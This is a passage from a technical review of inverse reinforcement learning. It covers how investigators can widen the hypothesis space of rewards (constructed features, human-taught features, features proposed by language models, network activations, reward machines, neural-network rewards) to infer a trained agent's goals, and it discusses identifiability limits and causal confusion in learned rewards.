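
One test used a simulated highway with two expert driving policies as demonstrators. The "lawful" policy didn't speed in the right-hand lane, and the "outlaw" policy didn't speed near police cars. The table gives the results for the lawful policy.

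| Method | Mispredicted actions | Gap in feature totals | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| Feature construction | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Boosting, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Boosting, starting from all components | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Maximum margin planning, fixed features | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method, fixed features | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |

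Boosting is another way to construct features. It trains a classifier to distinguish states on the example path from states on the best path under the current reward, then adds the classifier as a feature. The version that started with a speed feature matched the expert's average speed exactly. But on a new stretch of road, Levine and colleagues saw it sometimes speed in the right-hand lane, so an investigator who checked only the average speed would have accepted a wrong reward.

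Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to Bayesian IRL. Each composite feature combines simple properties or their negations, such as "near a red object and not near a blue one". The prior sets no limit on the number of composites but gives higher probability to rewards that use few properties. A sampling algorithm searches over the composites and their weights together, using the Boltzmann likelihood.

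In one test, a planner moved around a 32 × 32 grid of coloured objects. The true reward was 1 for being close to both a colour-1 and a colour-2 object, −2 for being close to colour 1 but not to colour 2, and 0 otherwise. The method returned four composite features, while the method of Levine and colleagues returned 21. Two of the four exactly matched the conditions in the true reward, but the other two involved an irrelevant third colour. The inferred penalty was about 2.2 times the bonus within nine squares of an object of that colour, close to the true ratio of 2, but only about 1.3 times the bonus elsewhere. The composites still led to better policies than the 21 features.

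Choi and Kim also used human demonstrations, from 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis. On held-out trips, their method predicted 86.3% of turns correctly, compared with 85.0% for Bayesian IRL with the simple properties alone and 77.1% for the shortest route. The strongest inferred preference was to avoid hard left turns.

These methods only recombine properties that somebody has listed. The taxi list covered the type of road, its speed limit, its lanes, whether it was one-way and the angle of the turn, but not traffic. If a driver avoids a street because it is jammed, no combination of the listed properties can represent that reason. Similarly, the investigator who recorded only A can build "not A" from it, but not B.

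Two later methods don't need a list of properties, but they still depend on what is recorded in the state. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) builds candidate features from polynomials of the state variables. For a state variable x, the candidates include x and x², and a policy that matches the demonstrator's averages for both also matches the mean and variance of x. The method keeps the candidates whose totals correlate with a trajectory's probability. It recovered rewards that captured expert policies in several control tasks. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) also selects a few nonlinear functions of the states in expert trajectories. Both methods could find that an agent cares about the square of its speed, but not that it cares about a warning light that isn't recorded in the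 state.

### Asking a person to teach the feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, ask a person for data about the missing feature alone. The demonstrator is someone who corrects a robot arm while it carries a cup, and the method has four steps:

1. Estimate β for the correction. If it is below a threshold, treat the known features as insufficient.
2. Ask for "feature traces". For each one, the person moves the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop outwards.
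3. Train a small neural network φ(s), with values between 0 and 1, so that φ falls along every trace.
4. Add φ to the reward with a weight of zero, then use the original correction to update the weight.

Step 3 needs only the order of the states along a trace, so the person doesn't have to put numbers on them. The model allows for an unsteady hand by treating each pair of states as a noisy comparison:

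P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 such pairs. Ten traces of that length give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 comparisons that push φ towards one shared value at the start of every trace and another at the end. Without these 90, the network could learn to order the states correctly within each trace but put different traces on different scales.

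A person familiar with the method first taught six features on a real robot arm. Bobu and colleagues compared each learned feature with the intended one at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the intended ones. The exception was a complex feature that penalised collisions with two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them.

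They then compared the method with deep IRL, which fits a neural-network reward to demonstrations of the whole task. In each of three tasks, the program started with two features and lacked a third that mattered. Deep IRL had the same two features and longer examples, averaging 61 states per demonstration. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the true ones at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. Their error fell steadily as traces were added, but extra demonstrations did not consistently improve deep IRL's rewards. The trace-based rewards also produced better trajectories on 100 random pairs of start and goal positions.

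One likely reason is that a good demonstration avoids the space above the laptop, so it contains little information about how bad that space is, while a trace starts there. A demonstration also combines information about which features matter and how much they matter, but a trace isolates a single feature.

The program still needed a person to choose its inputs. When the network received both positions and orientations, it picked up accidental correlations between them, so Bobu and colleagues show results for networks trained on one or the other. To choose, the person has to know roughly what the missing feature is about.

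Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were far better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than the experts' (p = 0.096). Rewards built on them also beat deep IRL trained on expert demonstrations from the real arm. However, the researchers told the participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can teach a feature they have noticed only through a vague dissatisfaction with the robot.

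*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to rewards in which a person teaches every feature from scratch. The extended method beat deep IRL in most cases, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) fits a neural-network reward to all of a person's input. This avoids the need to isolate a feature and makes the hypothesis space much wider.

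### Asking a language model for candidates

A language model can propose features in words and write the code that measures them. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a structured conversation between two models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They list objectives that people might have, work out which ones they can measure from the environment's observations, and write those as Python functions. The objectives discarded as unmeasurable are worth keeping, because they suggest what else to record.

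In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes features for a gridworld, such as a function that returns 1 when the square directly ahead holds a key. It also writes a policy that uses these features. When the policy fails, the researchers describe the failure and ask for a correction. An investigator could use the same loop by describing runs that the current reward mispredicts and asking the model what feature would explain them.

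There seems to be no published figure for how often a language model proposes the missing feature. The closest results concern other problems. In *Masked IRL* (2025), for example, a language model uses an instruction to decide which parts of the state matter, and training discourages the reward from depending on the rest. This reduces accidental correlations by removing inputs, but it doesn't add missing features. The demonstrator is a simulated human whose preferences involve up to five known features.

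To measure a success rate for trained agents, researchers would need agents whose learned goals they know but the language model doesn't. The language model may have read about Langosco and colleagues' agents, which are otherwise obvious candidates, so a fair test would need new ones.

A modest success rate might be enough, because proposing features takes little compute. Suppose a model proposes twenty features, each with an independent 10% chance of being right. The probability that at least one is right is 0.88. But if each wrong feature has a 5% chance of fitting the agent's choices by accident, nineteen wrong ones produce at least one false match with probability 0.62. The investigator would have to use new environments to distinguish between the features that fit.

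The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because a language model draws on what people write about, so its proposals are likely to share blind spots. It may readily suggest "the right-hand end of the level" for the CoinRun agent, but "an empty square on the left", the rule that the wall-following agent learned, is a less obvious thing for anyone to care about.

### Taking features from the agent's network

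Using the agent's own activations as features avoids this problem because they reflect distinctions the agent makes. Let z(s) be the activations of some layer when the agent is in state s. An investigator could fit a reward R(s) = w · z(s) by Bayesian IRL, preferably after reducing z to a few interpretable features.

For example, if the network that tried to collect pictures of keys has an internal feature that responds to both real keys and pictures of them, a reward on that feature would predict the agent's odd behaviour in the corner of the screen.

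Researchers have tried parts of this approach, but there seems to be no published experiment that fits a reward over a trained agent's internal features and then tests its predictions in new settings. Mini and colleagues found channels that tracked the cheese and redirected the agent by editing them, but they predicted the agent's choices from distances they had measured themselves. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* describes earlier work that trained a feature network with a self-supervised loss (one that needs no human labels) and fitted a reward using rankings of trajectories. Those features came from a network built to infer the reward, so they don't show what the demonstrator represents.

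The choice of layer also matters. The last layer of a policy network usually computes a score for each action, and the network chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these scores. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a reward equal to each action's score minus the highest score in that state therefore fits the behaviour perfectly, but it is another reward that copies the policy. Taking features from earlier layers, or using rewards that depend only on the state, reduces this risk.

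Even then, a layer may have thousands of activations, and many weightings of them will explain the same runs. As with AlphaZero's mobile pieces, the investigator would also have to test whether a feature with a large fitted weight is only a means to something else.

### When the list is complete but the evidence is thin

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a problem that looks similar but needs a different remedy. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may focus on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot has a feature for that distance, but can't tell whether the person doesn't care about it or just wasn't paying attention to it.

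Their model gives every feature its own rationality parameter:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)), summed over the features i of trajectory τ.

If βᵢ is zero, the weight θᵢ has no effect on behaviour, so the demonstrations look the same whether the feature matters or not. Merker and colleagues detect such features by how much they vary across demonstrations. A person who attends to the laptop keeps a similar distance from it every time, while the distance varies widely for someone who doesn't. To decide what counts as wide variation, they simulate demonstrators who optimise different subsets of the features. They then name the doubtful feature in plain language, ask for new demonstrations, and weight these more heavily for that feature.

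With simulated demonstrators, this method recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features, whichever of four features had received no attention. When four irrelevant objects were then added, GPT-5.2 removed them from the list before the variance test. The model had to choose among eight named features, which is easier than proposing one that is not on the list.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. The normalised reward improved by 0.021 on average when the robot named the doubtful feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed its current behaviour. Most of the benefit depended on the weighting, since the reward fell by 0.017 when the same explained demonstrations were used without it. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanations and not the detection.

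Merker and colleagues assume that the candidate list includes every feature that matters. If distance from the laptop isn't on the list, the method never computes its variance or generates a query about it. More demonstrations would make the weight estimates for the listed features more precise, but the hypothesis space still wouldn't include the reason for the person's route.

The variance test could still help screen proposals from the other routes. If a language model suggests fifty features for a trained agent, the investigator could compare how much each one varies in the agent's runs with how much it varies in other policies' runs. "An empty square on the left" would stand out for the wall-following agent because it is nearly always true. But a feature can vary little because the environment keeps it fixed, or because it accompanies something else the agent pursues.

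### Replacing the teacher with chosen starting states

An investigator can't rely on a trained agent to supply feature traces or to describe its own goal. The investigator also can't direct an agent's attention to a feature, the way Merker and colleagues did with people. The investigator can supply the traces, but only for features they have already thought of.

The investigator can start the agent in any state the simulator allows, which helps with boosting, for example. Levine and colleagues attribute boosting's weakness to classifiers that compare only the example path with the path the current reward would choose. With a trained agent, the investigator could make that comparison from thousands of starting states. Agent A would depart from the predictions of a pill-only reward almost exactly when the floor pointed away from the pill. A classifier trained on those failed predictions could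 identify floor type as the missing feature even if no one had suspected it, provided the log recorded floor type.

An investigator could also replace the comparisons in a feature trace by choosing where the agent starts. Suppose the known features give two squares the same value, but an agent that starts midway between them goes to the first in 90% of runs. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, going to the first square is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than going to the second, and a missing feature might explain the difference. After testing many such pairs, the investigator could train a network on the differences, much as Bobu and colleagues trained theirs on traces.

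This remains a proposal, and it lacks one advantage of a human teacher. A person giving a trace ignores everything except the feature, but an agent's choice reflects all the later reward it acts as if it expects. The agent may prefer a square because a key lies beyond it, even if keys matter only for opening a door. Ending each run at the chosen square wouldn't remove this preference, because the agent learned its policy in an environment where runs continued past that square. The investigator would have to remove the door, or recover the reward from the values using a transition function that matches the agent's expectations.

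## What does a wider hypothesis space cost?

Each feature or memory node that an investigator adds makes the hypothesis space more likely to contain the agent's goal, but also adds candidates that fit the behaviour exactly as well as the right one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* notes that restricting rewards to depend on the state and action, but not the next state, can only reduce this ambiguity, while dropping the Markov requirement adds new kinds of ambiguity.

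### Changes that leave behaviour the same

The ambiguity that remains with unlimited data depends on how the agent chooses actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* proves that if the agent follows the Boltzmann model with a known β, the investigator can recover the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the average the same. If β is unknown, the investigator also can't determine the reward's scale.

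Far more rewards fit an agent that only ever takes the best actions, choosing at random between ties. A reward R₂ explains such an agent whenever some function Ψ satisfies

Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), summed over s′,

with equality for exactly the actions the agent takes. Ψ acts as a new value function, and the condition requires only that every other action be worse by some amount. In the corridor, the choices of a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 show that turning left at J costs it 1.39. A perfect optimiser's choices show only that turning left costs something. The optimiser also never enters some squares, and its behaviour says almost nothing about the reward there.

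This ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the investigator's question. Most kinds of data meet this condition when the investigator wants to find the best policy in the same environment. In a new environment, potential shaping is still harmless if the reward can depend on the next state, because shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Redistribution can change which policies are optimal there, as the slippery grid showed.

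Suppose an action leads to room X with probability 0.9 and room Y with probability 0.1, and the true reward is 1 in either case. A reward of 102 for reaching X and −908 for reaching Y has the same average, so the agent would behave identically under both. If the probabilities change to 0.8 and 0.2, the average under the second reward falls to −100. The paper proves that wherever the transition probabilities change, even slightly, for any average one picks there is a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average under the new probabilities.

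Restricting rewards to states and actions rules out redistribution, but it makes shaping dangerous, because a shaped reward then has to incorporate where each action led before the environment changed. That is why the reward A(s, a) still favoured turning right at J after the wall went up. If the same reward had depended on the next square, turning left would have been worth −1.39 and pushing against the wall forever −7.29, so turning left would correctly have ranked higher.

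A second environment removes some of the ambiguity. An investigator who observes the agent under both sets of probabilities has two equations for the two unknown rewards and can reject 102 and −908. Most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so a new environment often helps more than a new kind of data.

### Is it the reward or the planning?

These results assume that the investigator knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study human preferences, but their proofs cover any deterministic policy π. A "planner" p maps each reward R to a policy. The investigator knows π perfectly and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

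Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the policy π, because one possible planner ignores the reward it is given and always returns π. So someone who acts on the inferred reward can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible policy's.

The natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and show that three useless pairs are close to the minimum:

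- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with the reward that copies π;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that copying reward.

Any pair that produces π can serve as a program for π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest such program. The three useless pairs need only that program and a few extra lines.

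The planner that ignores its input can compute π without storing a long table of moves. It can contain the true planner and the true reward as a subroutine, while the pair still lists the agent's reward as zero. So even after the investigator has seen many environments, a real goal such as "go to the charger" may not give the shorter explanation, although it is shorter than the table.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative support, that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to specify the size of every bias. They show, without relying on this conjecture, that reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its input gives a pair about as long as the original. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a robot that wants to reach the charger from one that wants to avoid it and always chooses the worst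 way of doing so.

They propose adding normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about planning or rewards that don't come from observation. The Boltzmann model with a positive β is one such assumption. In the A/B example, "wants A" with β = 2 and "avoids A" with β = −2 predict the same choice probabilities, and only the requirement that β be positive rules out the second. An agent's training history doesn't help distinguish them, because the two agents would behave identically and training would reinforce both.

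Observing the agent in several environments doesn't help either, since a planner that ignores its reward can reproduce the behaviour in all of them. Weighting simplicity differently also doesn't help, because a prior that mainly penalises complex planners favours the copying reward, and one that mainly penalises complex rewards favours the zero reward. The prior has to include assumptions about how agents actually plan. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one promising attempt, which starts from noisy rationality and lets a flexible planner adapt to the data. They also infer that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's preferences.

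How much this argument matters depends on what the investigator wants to do with the reward. The robot that wants the charger and the robot that wants to avoid it but acts against its own goal do the same thing in every situation. Both descriptions therefore predict behavior equally well if each reward stays with its planner. The harm comes when someone gives the reward to a different planner, as a machine built to serve human preferences would.

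### How quickly reward machines multiply

A reward machine with n nodes, m labels and G possible reward values consists of two tables with nm entries each. Each entry in the first table is one of n next nodes, and each entry in the second is one of G rewards, so there are (nG)^(nm) possible machines. With three labels and two reward values, there are 8 possible machines with one node, 4,096 with two, 10,077,696 with three and about 69 billion with four.

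Some of these machines are redundant. Topper and colleagues exclude those with unreachable nodes or with no reward anywhere, which leaves 3,528 of the 4,096 two-node machines. Each remaining three-node machine appears twice, the second time with its second and third nodes swapped.

A large hypothesis space can take too long to search exhaustively. Topper and colleagues had millions of candidate machines in their gridworlds. They estimate that comparing every pair, as the 2017 method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues does, would take weeks or months. They instead sampled between 1,000 and 10,000 machines in each run and kept the best from three runs, which doesn't guarantee that they found the best one overall.

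The extra evidence needed is modest by comparison. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to two and three nodes, and to every table of the same size. A given three-node table is then initially about 2,460 times less probable than a given two-node one. Each choice that the three-node machine predicts correctly, and to which the two-node machine gives even odds, doubles the odds in favour of the three-node machine, so twelve such choices are enough to make it the more probable of the two.

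More data can't distinguish reward machines that differ only in how they treat a label the agent never encounters. A simplicity prior like Topper and colleagues' would leave out any rule about that label. This is a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that the agent has no such rule.

The number of nodes is usually unknown too. Topper and colleagues suggest sampling machines of different sizes but haven't tested this. Shehab and colleagues add a node only when no smaller machine works, which can miss a stage of the task that has no visible effect, as in their block-stacking example.

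### Neural-network rewards

The widest hypothesis space in common use is a neural network that maps the raw state, and often the action, to a reward. It needs no hand-made list of features, but it may rely on a feature that is only correlated with the one that matters, which researchers call causal confusion.

The main experiments use preference learning, which takes pairs of runs with the better run labelled and fits a reward network to give the better runs higher total reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), the runs came from policies trained by reinforcement learning on a known reward, with random actions mixed in. A program used that reward to label the pairs. The researchers fitted a network to 52,326 comparisons, then trained new agents on the learned reward.

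| Task for a simulated robot arm | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse policy above the better one, so the fault was in the reward, not in the training of the new agents. In the feeding task, almost every recorded run brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, whereas the true reward used the absolute distance. The new agent therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, a slight correlation between speed and reward was enough to make the arm spin.

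Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably predict how good the resulting policy would be. Some reward networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance on the reaching task but not on the feeding task, where the misleading input was also relevant. When the researchers hid information about the food from the reward network in another feeding test, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. An agent with the same limited view still succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward. Even a neural network has a misspecified hypothesis space if its inputs leave out something the goal depends on.

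More data and larger networks didn't solve the scratching task, even though the inputs contained all the necessary low-level information. Adding one hand-made input, which recorded whether the robot had performed the scratching motion, greatly improved the result.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning to handle either the larger or the smaller of two cubes. The preference labels always favoured the larger cube, which kept the same colour throughout training in each task. Swapping the colours in the picking task reduced the learned reward's accuracy from 98% to 54%. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the reward depended mostly on colour.

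Training one reward on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised the figure from 17% to 53%. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison raised it to 96%. The network summarizes each run, and the method forces the part of that summary that aligns with the stated reason to account for the preference.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tried to choose better comparisons instead. In three of their six gridworld tasks, a simulated agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. The water is calm when the agent stops at the goal, so a network may learn to reward calm water. Their method keeps a probability distribution over networks and selects runs to compare that should reduce its uncertainty most. In one of these tasks, the average return rose from 8.70 to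 17.65, mainly because fewer of the five training runs learned the wrong goal. The method had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical evidence isn't strong.

Rewards built from language models have the same weakness. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists response length and style as typical features that can affect a response's score but shouldn't. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model was trained to pick the odd one out of five foods, where the other four always came from one category, such as fruit. On other categories it often did no better than chance, probably because it had learned to pick whichever food wasn't a fruit.

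All these rewards were meant to capture a labeller's standard. The trained agents only supplied the runs, and no one tried to infer what they were pursuing. A network fitted to an agent's own choices would face the same difficulty, though. In the training mazes of Déletang and colleagues' agent A, for example, it could reward either the pill or the floor and fit the agent's choices equally well.

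### Choosing how wide to start

An investigator can start with a narrow space and widen it when the fit is poor. The scratching result supports this approach, as does Bobu and colleagues' finding that rewards built on taught features beat deep IRL. A narrow space also makes some failures visible, such as when state-only rewards couldn't explain the agent circling the ring. But the approach only works if the misfit shows up, and it didn't when people who kept the cup away from their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop.

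The alternative is to start with a wide space and a strong prior. *Masked IRL* gives a reward network all 19 numbers that describe the scene. It discourages the network from using the ones that a language model labels irrelevant but doesn't delete them, so a wrong label makes the true goal harder to learn without excluding it. The method did up to 15% better than earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data. However, the prior came from instructions that described the preference being learned, just as the stated reasons did in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. For a trained agent, the investigator would have to guess what matters, and a strong prior based on a bad guess could do more harm than a weak one.

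A third strategy is to keep several spaces and compare their predictions. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) offers a way to measure how much error their disagreement could cause. The method keeps every reward that fits the data and gives the answer whose largest possible error is smallest. Suppose the candidate rewards differ on how much better one route is than another, with values from −2 to 6. The best answer is 2, with an error of at most 4. If a wider space adds a candidate with a value of −6, the best answer becomes 0 and the largest possible error rises to 6. If all the new candidates fall within the old range, the best answer and its largest possible error stay the same.

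This strategy suits trained agents because the investigator can create the situations in which the candidates disagree. If there are tests that each eliminate half of the remaining candidates, 24 are enough to narrow ten million reward machines down to one. Shehab and colleagues' chosen state sequences worked in much this way, though their demonstrator was a planner rather than a trained agent. No published study seems to compare the three strategies on a trained agent. Lazzati and Metelli's bound also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. If the agent responds to a warning light that none of the spaces includes, their candidates may all make the same wrong prediction, and the calculated error would be zero.
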